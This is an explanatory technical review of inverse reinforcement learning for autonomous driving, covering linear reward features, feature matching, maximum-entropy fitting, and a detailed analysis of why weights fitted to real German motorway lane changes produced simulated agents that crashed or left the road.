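# Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous driving: hand-chosen features, learned weights and differences between people

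## Reward functions, features and weights in driving

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer what a person is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which is a rule that scores behaviour, and an algorithm finds high-scoring behaviour by trial and error. An IRL algorithm is instead given the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Researchers have applied IRL to driving since at least 2004, because good driving is hard to define in a written rule but easy to record.

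An automated car's planner, the software that picks the trajectory the car will follow, needs a rule for scoring trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of positions, speeds and controls over a stretch of time. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) describes the usual planning problem as finding the controls with the lowest total cost over the coming time steps, subject to the vehicle's dynamics, limits on its state and controls, and the condition that the car stays in free space. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed, so an engineer can work with either.

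In most of the driving work the reward function is a weighted sum:

$$R(\tau) = w \cdot f(\tau) = w_1 f_1(\tau) + w_2 f_2(\tau) + \dots + w_k f_k(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory. Each $f$ is a feature, a number the designer chooses to compute from the car's state or trajectory, such as its distance from the lane centre. Each $w$ is a weight, which IRL learns from demonstrations, the recorded trajectories of human drivers. The designer therefore decides which features can affect the reward, and the demonstrations determine only how much each one counts. This gives a simple way to describe differences between people, as different weights on the same features. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), give all demonstrators the same features but let each type of demonstrator have its own weights. One of their motivating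 cases is cautious and aggressive city drivers.

### Why designers learn the weights

Most people could list what matters when driving on a motorway. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng named following distance, the curb, pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. It is harder to decide how much each should count against the others, such as how many seconds stuck behind a truck would justify a lane change. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could specify these weights confidently. They reported that engineers usually adjusted the reward by hand instead, until the behaviour looked right.

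Hand adjustment was still the norm well over a decade later. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and contacted the teams behind ten of them. Eight teams described how they had designed their reward function, and all eight had started with a linear reward, then changed the weights or features by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. A typical example is *Quadratic Q-network for Learning Continuous Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which combines safety, comfort and efficiency features linearly and treats the weights as settings to tune over repeated training runs.

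Knox and colleagues also compared how such reward functions score a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both scores, seven scored the crash higher. This happens with a function that rewards progress at every step whenever the reward for half a trip's progress exceeds the collision penalty, since the parked car scores zero. They then worked out the crash rate at which each function scores driving and staying parked equally. Under the strictest of the nine, driving still scores as well as staying parked when the car crashes about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world caution shouldn't be expected, and all of them date from 2017 to 2020. Still, their designers were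 specialists, and the error was in the weights, which are the hardest part of a reward function to judge by eye.

In more recent work, who tunes the weights has changed more than how they are tuned. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) reports that most earlier research set the weights from expert knowledge. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model receives the current weights, a description of the scene and a request from the user, and returns a whole number from 0 to 10 as the weight for every term in the planner's cost function. This is convenient for a passenger who wants a gentler ride, but the model still sets the weights by a judgement about words, without using any record of anyone's driving.

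*Balancing Progress and Safety* lists three drawbacks of IRL: it needs a large amount of high-quality data, it generalises poorly, and its results are hard to explain. How serious these are depends on the form of the reward. A neural network with a million parameters needs a lot of data and is hard to explain, while a sum of about a dozen named terms needs much less data. Abbeel and Ng used only two minutes of driving per style.

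### Copying actions and inferring a reward

Behaviour cloning is a more direct way to use demonstrations, because it copies the driver without learning a reward. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes it as ordinary supervised learning, in which the algorithm fits a policy (a rule that gives an action for each situation) to the expert's policy. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), write that behaviour cloning is about how the expert acts, while inverse reinforcement learning is about why.

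Copying fails when the car meets situations that the demonstrations do not cover, and small errors lead it into such situations. A car following a cloned policy drifts slightly, reaches a position the human driver was never in, makes a worse choice there, and drifts further. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that has to cross a city quickly after seeing some expert routes. Behaviour cloning may teach it to turn right at a particular intersection, which is no help at an intersection the expert never visited. IRL may teach it that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which it can apply anywhere on the map. The car needs to generalise even more on a highway because, as Abbeel and Ng pointed out, the surrounding traffic is different every time.

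Abbeel and Ng tested the claim on a grid of 128 by 128 cells where they knew the true reward. The grid was divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. An expert moved about the grid optimally, and several algorithms learned from samples of its movements. The IRL method came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations. An algorithm that repeated whatever the expert had done in the same cell, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. The comparison favors IRL somewhat, because the true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features given to the algorithm, which is not guaranteed for a human driver.

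IRL also requires more computation than behaviour cloning, which fits one policy once. An IRL algorithm has to work out how a car would drive under each set of weights it tries.

### Five driving styles on a simulated highway

In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, a simulated car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second (56 mph), faster than everything else on the road, so it keeps coming up behind slower cars. The road has three lanes and an off-road strip on each side. The car has five actions, one for each lane and one for each strip. Because it cannot brake, going off the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a collision.

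The reward has 15 features. Five mark which lane or off-road strip the car is in, so the average value of a lane feature is in effect the share of time the car spends in that lane. The other ten mark the distance to the closest car in the same lane, rounded to whole car lengths from −7 to +2, where zero means a collision.

One author drove in the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. "Nice" avoids collisions above all and prefers lanes further to the right, with off-road driving as the last choice. "Nasty" hits as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" keeps to the right lane but leaves the road to avoid cars in it. "Right lane nasty" drives off the road on the right and comes back to hit cars in the right lane. "Middle lane" stays in the middle and ignores other traffic, crashing into any cars in its way. The unsafe styles were included because an algorithm with a built-in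 idea of good driving would have failed on them.

These are the weights behind the policy that Abbeel and Ng selected for each style, for the six features they printed:

| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
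| Right lane nice | −0.106 | −0.005 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.108 | 0.000 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Middle lane | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

The learned weights mostly have the expected signs. Collisions carry a negative weight for both nice drivers and a positive one for both nasty drivers. For the driver who ignored traffic, the collision weight is close to zero relative to the lane weights in the same row. The rows do not share a scale, so comparing sizes down a column would be misleading. Some details fit less well. The "nice" driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left lane, but the two weights are practically equal. The "right lane nasty" driver spent 71% of the time off the road and 29% in the right lane, yet the right lane has a slightly larger weight than off-road driving. A weight is the reward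 per unit of a feature, and the time a driver spends somewhere also depends on where the other cars are.

Abbeel and Ng judged by eye that the algorithm had reproduced every driving style, and chose by inspection which of the policies from 30 rounds of learning to keep. They could not report a score because no true reward existed for these demonstrations, but they could compare average feature values. The nice teacher spent 60% of the time in the right lane, 20% in the middle and 13% in the left, and the learned policy spent 60%, 23% and 9%. The learned policy matched the nasty teacher less closely. It spent 32% of the time in the middle lane, compared with the teacher's 47%, and caused slightly more collisions.

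### Why matching the averages is enough

Comparing average features may look like a weak test. For a linear reward it is all the test one needs, and the argument takes three lines. Write $\mu(\pi)$ for the feature values that a policy $\pi$ produces on average, added up over time with later moments counting a little less. Since the reward at each moment is $w \cdot f$, and the weights do not change along the way, the total expected reward of the policy is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Now let $w^*$ be the teacher's true weights, which nobody knows, and $\mu_E$ the teacher's average features. The difference in performance between the learned policy and the teacher is

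$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w^*\| \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \;\le\; \epsilon$$

provided that the weight vector has length at most 1 and the two sets of averages lie within $\epsilon$ of each other. The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The unknown weights drop out. Whatever the teacher cared about, a policy with nearly the same averages does nearly as well by the teacher's own standard, as long as that standard is a weighted sum of the listed features.

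In the highway figures for the nice style, the six printed feature averages of the teacher and the learned policy are about 0.05 apart. So for any weight vector of length at most 1 on those six features, their average rewards per time step differ by at most about 0.05. For the nasty style the distance is about 0.19, so the guarantee is much looser.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds such a policy by building a collection of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. In each round, it finds the weights under which the teacher beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the teacher a margin above $\epsilon$. Abbeel and Ng proved that this happens after a limited number of rounds, and that the collection then contains a policy within $\epsilon$ of the teacher under the true reward.

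Abbeel and Ng's proof guarantees performance, but not that the learned weights match the teacher's, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The guarantee also depends on the feature list. If the teacher's real reward includes something the designer left out, the bound on the performance gap grows in proportion to the largest size of the omitted part. An omission can therefore do a great deal of harm if it dominates the reward in some situations.

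### The maximum-entropy model

Drivers are inconsistent. The same person overtakes a truck one day and stays behind it the next, and no single set of weights makes both choices optimal. Feature matching alone does not resolve this, because many different mixtures of behaviour have the same average features. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues proposed using the probability distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as random as possible while still reproducing the observed average features. Any other choice would favour some trajectories for no reason found in the features.

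The form of the answer follows from a standard calculation. Maximise $-\sum p(\tau)\log p(\tau)$ subject to the matching condition, with one multiplier $w_k$ for each feature. Setting the derivative to zero makes $\log p(\tau)$ equal to $w \cdot f(\tau)$ plus a constant, so

$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f(\tau))}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(w \cdot f(\tau'))$$

The multipliers are the reward weights. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The model therefore allows for mistakes and changes of mind, with large mistakes less likely than small ones.

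Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. With $m$ demonstrations whose average features are $\tilde f$, the average log-likelihood is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(\tau_i \mid w) = w \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(w)$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $w_k$ is $\tilde f_k$. For the second term,

$$\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial w_k} = \frac{1}{Z(w)} \sum_{\tau} f_k(\tau)\exp(w \cdot f(\tau)) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid w)\, f_k(\tau)$$

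which is the value of feature $k$ that the model expects under its present weights. The gradient is the difference between the two, observed minus expected. If people show more of a feature than the model expects, its weight goes up. At the best weights the gradient is zero, so the expected features equal the observed ones, and that is Abbeel and Ng's matching condition again. When actions have predictable results the log-likelihood has no false peaks, and simple uphill steps will do. With costs in place of rewards the signs flip. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in an extended abstract also titled *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability as proportional to $\exp(-w \cdot f)$, and the gradient becomes expected minus observed.

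Because the model assigns probability to whole trajectories, equally good routes are equally likely. Ziebart and colleagues illustrated this with three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that assigns probability one decision at a time gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each, even though a driver would have no reason to prefer the separate route.

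"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its model on route choice, using over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The model used 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% when predicting the fastest route. The gain is modest, and it concerns which streets a driver takes, a much coarser choice than where to position the car in its lane.

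### A worked example

A driver comes up behind a truck and can stay behind it, overtake with a wide gap, or overtake with a narrow one. Suppose the cost function has two features, speed shortfall (how far the car's speed is below the driver's desired speed) and closeness to the truck, and both weights start at 1.

| Option | Speed shortfall | Closeness | Total cost | exp(−cost) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
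| Stay behind | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.497 | 0.316 |
| Wide overtake | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.670 | 0.426 |
| Narrow overtake | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.407 | 0.258 |

The probabilities are the entries in the fifth column divided by their sum, 1.574. The expected speed shortfall is 0.316 × 0.6 + 0.426 × 0.1 + 0.258 × 0.0, or about 0.23. The same calculation for closeness gives about 0.39.

If the driver takes the wide overtake, the observed costs are 0.1 for slowness and 0.3 for closeness. Expected minus observed cost is about (0.13, 0.09), so both weights rise. The wide overtake is better than the model's average on both features, though it is the best option on neither. The choice therefore suggests that the driver minds slowness and closeness more than the current weights imply. A full step along the gradient raises the weights to 1.13 and 1.09 and the probability of the wide overtake from 0.426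 to 0.437. If the driver had squeezed past instead, the gradient would have been about (0.23, −0.51), which would have raised the weight on slowness and greatly lowered the weight on closeness.

If the driver took the wide overtake every time, the best weights would grow without limit, because larger weights always make the option with the highest reward more likely. The best weights are finite when the choices vary. If, in ten trials, the driver overtakes wide seven times, stays behind the truck twice and makes one narrow overtake, they are about 4.1 for shortfall and 3.9 for closeness. The overall size of the weights therefore measures how consistent the driver is, and their ratio measures how the driver trades shortfall against closeness.

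Current systems use the same arithmetic on longer lists of options. In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026), a planner samples a finite set of candidate motions, and the one closest to what the driver did counts as the driver's choice. The fit keeps every cost weight at zero or above and subtracts a small penalty for large weights, which prevents the runaway growth just described.

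### The usual features

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts the goals in driving rewards into safety, comfort, progress and compliance with traffic rules, and finds that the published formulas are often poorly specified and take little account of context. IRL studies use more concrete quantities, most of which fall into six families, although the exact formulas vary between studies.

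- Lane features usually reward closeness to the middle of a lane, or lane centring. A centred car has room to err on both sides, and other drivers can predict where it will be.
- Boundary features penalise closeness to the edge of the road. Lane centring does not cover this, because half a metre off-centre is harmless beside an empty lane and serious beside a ditch.
- Speed features penalise the gap between the car's speed and a desired speed or the limit. Without one, staying parked is often the best trajectory, since a stationary car makes no lane errors and passengers feel no jolts.
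- Heading features penalise the angle between the car and the road. A car can be in the exact centre of its lane and still be pointing out of it, so heading picks up trouble before position does.
- Comfort features penalise hard acceleration, sharp steering and jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. Knox and colleagues noted that a reward for progress with no such term is indifferent to a rough ride.
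- Features for other vehicles, under the name of collision avoidance, penalise closeness in distance or in time. *Quadratic Q-network for Learning Continuous Control for Autonomous Vehicles* treats distance ahead and distance to the side separately, which makes sense because two metres is a normal gap beside a car and a dangerous one behind it.

Two common measures of closeness in time are time headway and time to collision. Time headway is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by one's own speed. Time to collision is the same gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car travelling at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind a car travelling at 20, has a headway of 2 seconds and a time to collision of 10 seconds. If the car in front speeds up to 25, the headway stays at 2 seconds, but there is no time to collision because the gap is no longer closing. Headway therefore reflects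 the risk that the car in front might brake, while time to collision reflects a danger already under way.

Not every driving task needs all six families. Li, Jin and colleagues, in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), find that a few quantities are often enough to describe the situation when following a car or keeping a lane, such as speed, relative speed, headway distance, steering angle and deviation from the path ahead. Some planners also forbid collisions outright instead of including them in the weighted sum, as in Hu and colleagues' free-space condition.

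Knox and colleagues classed features such as lane centring and distance from other vehicles as hints about how to drive rather than measures of what a drive should achieve. They argued that it is often easy to find situations where following such a hint makes the driving worse. One team in their review rewarded cars in a racing game for staying near the middle of the track and found that this made them miss the best racing line. The objection to these features is weaker in IRL, where the weight on lane centring is learned from people and can turn out small, but it still holds because the same weight applies on straights and in bends.

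Some recent planners use a neural network to produce the cost instead of a hand-written list of features. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) reviews planners that learn a cost for every patch of the scene around the car. It reports that they have often planned worse than networks that output a trajectory directly, partly because much of the learning goes into places the car could never reach. Its own method learns costs only for positions the car can reach, and trains them on what the expert did, the risk of collision, and whether the car would leave the road.

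## Four standard features tested on 5,581 real lane changes

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) predicted what other drivers would do using a reward function for motorway driving with only four of the usual features: speed, lane centring, boundary distance and collision avoidance. Automated cars of the time drove defensively because they mostly treated other cars as moving obstacles to avoid. Sadigh and colleagues instead modelled the nearby driver as someone maximising a learned reward, so their planner could account for that driver's reaction. In simulation, their car merged in front of people to make them slow down, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first.

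The weights came from one person driving in a simulator, and the user study also took place in a simulator, where people may take different risks because they cannot get hurt. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, therefore tested the reward on recordings of German motorway traffic. They replicated the version in Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, which included the mathematics and open code they needed. The planner acts on its predictions, so if it wrongly predicts that the driver in the next lane will stay there, it may accelerate just as that driver pulls out.

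### The four formulas

In the replicated model, the reward at each moment is

$$R = w_{\text{speed}} f_{\text{speed}} + w_{\text{lane}} f_{\text{lane}} + w_{\text{bound}} f_{\text{bound}} + w_{\text{coll}} f_{\text{coll}}$$

and the four features are

$$f_{\text{speed}} = (v - v_d)^2$$

$$f_{\text{lane}} = e^{-c\,(y_{lc} - y)^2}$$

$$f_{\text{bound}} = e^{-c\,(y_{rb} - y)^2}$$

$$f_{\text{coll}} = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y}\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x_o)^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{(y-y_o)^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)$$

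Here $x$ and $y$ are the car's positions along and across the road, $v$ is its forward speed and $v_d$ is the driver's desired speed. The lane centre is at $y_{lc}$ and the other car is at $(x_o, y_o)$. The road boundary, at $y_{rb}$, lies half a lane width outside the outermost marking. A careful driver should have a positive weight on the lane feature and negative weights on the other three, because those three features increase as the driving gets worse. The fitting procedure does not enforce these signs.

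A driver's desired speed can't be observed, and the recordings do not always include a speed limit, so Siebinga and colleagues used each car's highest observed speed as the desired speed. By this definition, a driver never exceeds the desired speed, and someone who speeds up to overtake spends most of the recording well below it.

The constants $c$, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set the shape of the features and are the same for every driver. Siebinga and colleagues tried 36 combinations on the first 15 demonstrations and counted how many of the resulting simulated drivers behaved acceptably. They chose $c = 0.14$, $\sigma_x = 15$ metres and $\sigma_y = 1.4$ metres. The chosen $c$ and $\sigma_y$ were the smallest values they tried, so the best $c$ may be lower. A smaller $\sigma_y$ would make little sense because, with 4-metre lanes and 2-metre-wide cars, a car already has to cross the marking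 before the collision feature makes much difference.

The following values are for a car in an outer lane 4 metres wide, drifting from the lane centre towards the edge of the road:

| Distance from lane centre | Distance from boundary | Lane feature | Boundary feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 4 m | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 m | 3.5 m | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| 1 m | 3 m | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| 1.5 m | 2.5 m | 0.73 | 0.42 |
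| 2 m (the marking) | 2 m | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The lane feature is $e^{-0.14 \times 4} = 0.57$ at the marking, and the boundary feature is $e^{-0.14 \times 16} = 0.11$ at the lane centre. The two features are always equal at the marking because it is equally far from the lane centre and the boundary. Between the centre and the marking, the lane feature falls by 0.43 and the boundary feature rises by 0.46, so they carry almost the same information on this side of the lane. A large lane weight therefore explains a driver keeping away from the edge about as well as a large negative boundary weight.

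The lane and boundary features are easier to tell apart when the car moves towards the inside of the road. After two metres, the lane feature is at 0.57 again, but the boundary feature has dropped below 0.01. On a carriageway with only two lanes, though, a car that moves left out of the right lane soon approaches the other boundary.

The collision feature is a smooth hill centred on the other car and stretched lengthwise. Its peak is only 0.0076, so its weight must be more than a hundred times the lane weight for it to count as much as the lane feature. For two cars in the same lane, the feature is at 61% of its peak when their centres are 15 metres apart, 14% at 30 metres and 1% at 45 metres. Two cars 5 metres long touch when their centres are 5 metres apart, and the feature is then at 95%. It therefore penalises a crash only about one and a half times as much as following with a 10-metre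 gap. It also ignores speed, so a stationary car 20 metres ahead counts the same as one pulling away at the same distance.

### A likelihood that looks only near the demonstration

Fitting the maximum-entropy model exactly requires a sum over every possible trajectory. This is manageable on a street map but not for a car with continuous steering and speed. Methods that divide the possible states into a grid become exponentially slower as the number of dimensions grows. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoided the sum by considering only trajectories close to the one the person took.

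Let $u$ be the driver's controls over a stretch of time and $r(u)$ the total reward they earn. With continuous controls, the sum becomes an integral of $e^{r(\tilde u)}$ over all possible controls $\tilde u$. Levine and Koltun approximated the reward of controls close to $u$ with a second-order expansion:

$$r(\tilde u) \approx r(u) + (\tilde u - u)^{T} g + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tilde u - u)^{T} H (\tilde u - u)$$

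The vector $g$ contains the slopes of the reward at the demonstration, and the matrix $H$, the Hessian, contains its curvatures. The function inside the integral is now a bell curve, whose integral has a known formula. The result is

$$\log P(u) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, g^{T} H^{-1} g + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(-H) - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

where $d$ is the number of control values. At a peak, the first term is zero if the slope is zero, and negative if the driver could still have gained by changing something slightly. The second term grows as the peak gets sharper. The best weights are therefore those that put the demonstration close to the top of a sharp peak.

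This makes the method fast, and it allows for people who are good at details but not at overall planning. Levine and Koltun's example is a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poor route. But the method compares the demonstration only with slight variations of itself. For a lane change, these include slightly earlier, later, faster or wider lane changes, but not staying behind the slower car. Weights can therefore fit a lane change well even if staying in the lane would earn a far higher reward.

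Levine and Koltun tested a version with a nonlinear reward in a driving simulator, using sixteen 13-second examples of an aggressive driver, an evasive driver and a tailgater. They compared the learned driving with held-out demonstrations. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h and the human 158.2. The other two styles matched less well. The learned tailgater averaged 97.5 km/h, compared with the human's 115.3, and the learned evasive driver spent 7.2 seconds close behind other cars, compared with the human's 4.5. Averages like these can look good even when some learned trajectories end in a crash.

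### Why 2,302 fits failed

The formula works only if the demonstration lies on a peak of the reward. In a valley, the approximate reward keeps increasing in some direction, so the integral is infinite. The determinant of $-H$ can then be negative, which leaves its logarithm undefined.

Siebinga and colleagues fitted a separate set of weights to each of 5,581 lane changes, and the procedure failed on 2,302 of them, or 41%. To find out why, they calculated the gradient of the likelihood with respect to each weight at the start of the fit. In 97% of the failed cases, the gradient pushed the speed weight towards positive values and was at least ten times as large for that weight as for any other. They found no such pattern in 100 randomly chosen successful fits. A positive speed weight would mean that the driver likes to be far from the desired speed.

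A simplified calculation suggests that the drivers need not have been so strange. Suppose that speed is the only feature and that the driver chooses the speed directly in every frame, as Siebinga and colleagues assumed when fitting. Write $D$ for the average of $(v - v_d)^2$ over the frames. Then the slope in each frame is $2w(v - v_d)$, the curvature is $2w$, and the average log-likelihood per frame is

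$$w D + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(-2w) + \text{constant}$$

Its derivative is $D + 1/(2w)$, which is zero at $w = -1/(2D)$, so the best weight is always negative. For a driver who is typically 5 metres per second below their own top speed, $D$ is 25 and the best weight is −0.02. If the search starts at −1, the derivative is 24.5, and a step of any ordinary size takes the weight past −0.02 and above zero, where the curvature has the wrong sign. Each stretch of driving contains five frames, so $\det(-H)$ is then a product of five negative numbers, which is negative, and the fit breaks down.

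In this simplified case, the cause is the step size combined with a feature that makes $D$ large. Siebinga and colleagues considered whether a feature based on the highest observed speed may be unsuitable for real traffic, or whether the fits might have succeeded if the speed weight had been restricted to negative values, but they left the question open. If the calculation carries over to the full reward, the failures would be concentrated among drivers whose speed changed a lot, such as those who were held up and then accelerated to overtake. The remaining 3,279 lane changes would then not be a random sample.

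Levine and Koltun anticipated this problem and added a dummy feature with no slope and a fixed downward curvature. They doubled its weight until every demonstration lay on a peak, then gradually reduced it to zero during the fit. *irl.py*, a short public script for fitting a similar reward, only subtracts a fixed 0.1 from each diagonal entry of the Hessian, which is enough for a shallow valley but not a deep one. The script also appears to contain a bug. Its loop over the road edges adds the last lane's feature instead of the edge's own, so its boundary weight is a second lane weight.

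### What the fitted drivers did

The recordings come from highD, a collection of car trajectories taken from drone footage of six places on German motorways. The drivers did not know they were being filmed, so they had no reason to drive differently. On average, a site covers 416 metres of road and a car stays in view for about 14 seconds. Siebinga and colleagues left out three of the 60 recordings because they included merging lanes.

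The test used only single lane changes to the left. German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and none of the four features represents that rule. Including lane changes to the right would have penalized the model for behavior it was not meant to explain.

For each successful fit, Siebinga and colleagues built an agent, a simulated driver that always picks the controls with the highest learned reward. They placed it where the human had started, in the same traffic, for the same length of time. The agent knew exactly how every neighbouring car would move. The researchers called this a best-case scenario because each agent was tested in the same scene its weights were learned from.

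They then sorted the agents by behavior, because an average error in position can hide a crash: an agent that hits a car in the next lane may still be close to the path the human took. They put every agent that collided in the collision group, even if it had changed lane first. They grouped the remaining agents by whether they left the road, then by whether they changed lane, and counted the rest as following the car ahead.

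| Behaviour | Agents | Share of agents | Share of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 1,318 | 40.2% | 100% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% | 0% |
| Followed the car ahead | 593 | 18.1% | 0% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% | 0% |

41.7% of the agents crashed or left the road, although the people they were modelled on did neither. Including the failed fits, the method reproduced 1,318 of the 5,581 lane changes, or 24%.

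The agents that did change lane left smaller safety margins than people. Siebinga and colleagues compared 1,076 pairs of agent and human at the moment of crossing the lane marking. They used inverse time to collision, which is zero when the gap is not closing. It averaged 0.19 per second for the humans and 0.47 for the agents, or times to collision of about 5.3 and 2.1 seconds. Average time headway was 1.05 seconds for the humans and 0.85 for the agents. Both differences were statistically significant but small relative to the spread between individual cases (0.30 and 0.23 on Cohen's scale, where 0.2 counts as small). Many agents changed lane at an ordinary distance, and others changed very late.

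The agents that followed the car ahead also differed from people. Human followers drift back and forth around a preferred gap, but most of these agents kept closing in, as if about to overtake, and ended up tailgating. A planner that relied on them would overestimate how aggressive other drivers are and might become overcautious.

### How a badly shaped feature leads to a crash

To find the causes, Siebinga and colleagues watched a random selection of the agents' trajectories. Many of the agents that crashed had learned from a driver who moved into a busy lane. The researchers did not count how many of the 875 collisions followed this pattern.

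An invented example shows how it works. A driver is in the right lane at 30 metres per second. A car 45 metres ahead in the same lane is travelling at 22 metres per second, and a car 20 metres ahead in the left lane is travelling at 30. Distances are measured between the cars' centres, and every car is 5 metres long.

| | Stay in the right lane | Move to the left lane |
|---|---|---|
| Collision feature, as a share of its full height | 0.02 | 0.41 |
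| Time headway | 1.3 s | 0.5 s |
| Time to collision | 5 s | none, as the gap is not closing |

A human would probably move left, because the car in the right lane will be a problem in 5 seconds and the car in the left lane will not. But the collision feature is about 23 times as large in the left lane. The crash then follows in five steps:

1. The human moves left, from a place where the collision feature is low to one where it is high.
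2. The width and length of the feature are fixed, so the fit can explain the move only with a low collision weight. A high weight would put the demonstration on a steep slope, far from any peak.
3. The agent starts in the same place with this low weight. Moving left would still increase the collision penalty, and it would also take the agent away from its lane centre. It stays in the right lane.
4. The agent catches up with the slower car. Braking would reduce the speed reward, while the low collision weight makes getting closer cheap.
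5. The agent drives into the car ahead.

The human changed lane to avoid a collision, but the model fitted to that manoeuvre implied that the human hardly minded collisions. Siebinga and colleagues pointed out that learning made the flaw worse. They would have expected the same feature with a sensible hand-picked weight to produce badly timed lane changes, but learning the weight from real driving produced crashes as well.

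They also found cases that no set of weights could have explained. A driver may join a slow, crowded left lane to pass a truck much further ahead. The benefit comes many seconds later, but the agents planned only a fifth of a second ahead.

### How much the test proves

The short planning horizon is the most serious limit. Siebinga and colleagues kept the five time steps of the original model but used the frame rate of the recordings, 25 per second, so each plan covered 0.2 seconds. At the average speed in the data, 29.7 metres per second, a car travels about 6 metres in that time. They capped sideways acceleration at 1.63 metres per second squared, the highest value in the recordings, so a car on a straight course could move only about 3 centimetres sideways within a plan. An agent could therefore never compare a finished lane change with staying in its lane, and it could change lane only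 if each small step to the side increased its reward almost at once.

Researchers have since used much longer horizons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) uses data from 47 people playing a highway overtaking game and considers planning depths of 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. A single time step in that study is as long as a whole plan in the German test. With a horizon of 5 seconds, the agent in the example above would predict the crash, but it might still brake instead of changing lane because the collision feature would have the same shape.

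Each agent also learned from a single lane change. Siebinga and colleagues expected more data to help only slightly, because they had traced the errors to the features rather than the weights. They are probably right that more data would not fix the shape of the collision feature. But the low collision weights came from demonstrations that all included a lane change, often into a crowded lane. Adding a few minutes of the same person following other cars at a safe distance could have raised those weights.

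The replica also differs from the original by Sadigh and colleagues, which had a fifth feature for the car's heading, used the speed limit as the desired speed, and rotated the collision feature to match the other car's heading. Siebinga and colleagues assumed that every car pointed straight along the road, which is harmless on a motorway, where cars are almost parallel. The change to the desired speed matters more because it probably contributed to the failed fits.

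The fitting and the test also differed in two other ways. The fitting assumed that drivers chose their speed directly, while the agents in the test chose accelerations. The maximum-entropy model used for the fitting allows for mistakes, but the agents always maximised their reward. Siebinga and colleagues suggested adding some randomness to the agents' choices in later work.

The test is strong evidence against this combination of features, fitting method and horizon, because the combination failed under conditions that favoured it. It is weaker evidence against the four features themselves, since only the collision feature had a clear fault of its own. Speed, lane position and road edge could all stay in a better model. A rerun with a longer horizon would show how much of the failure was due to short planning. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) made the training scripts for this public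 in *Code accompanying the paper Validating human driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicle*.

### Time-based features and later tests

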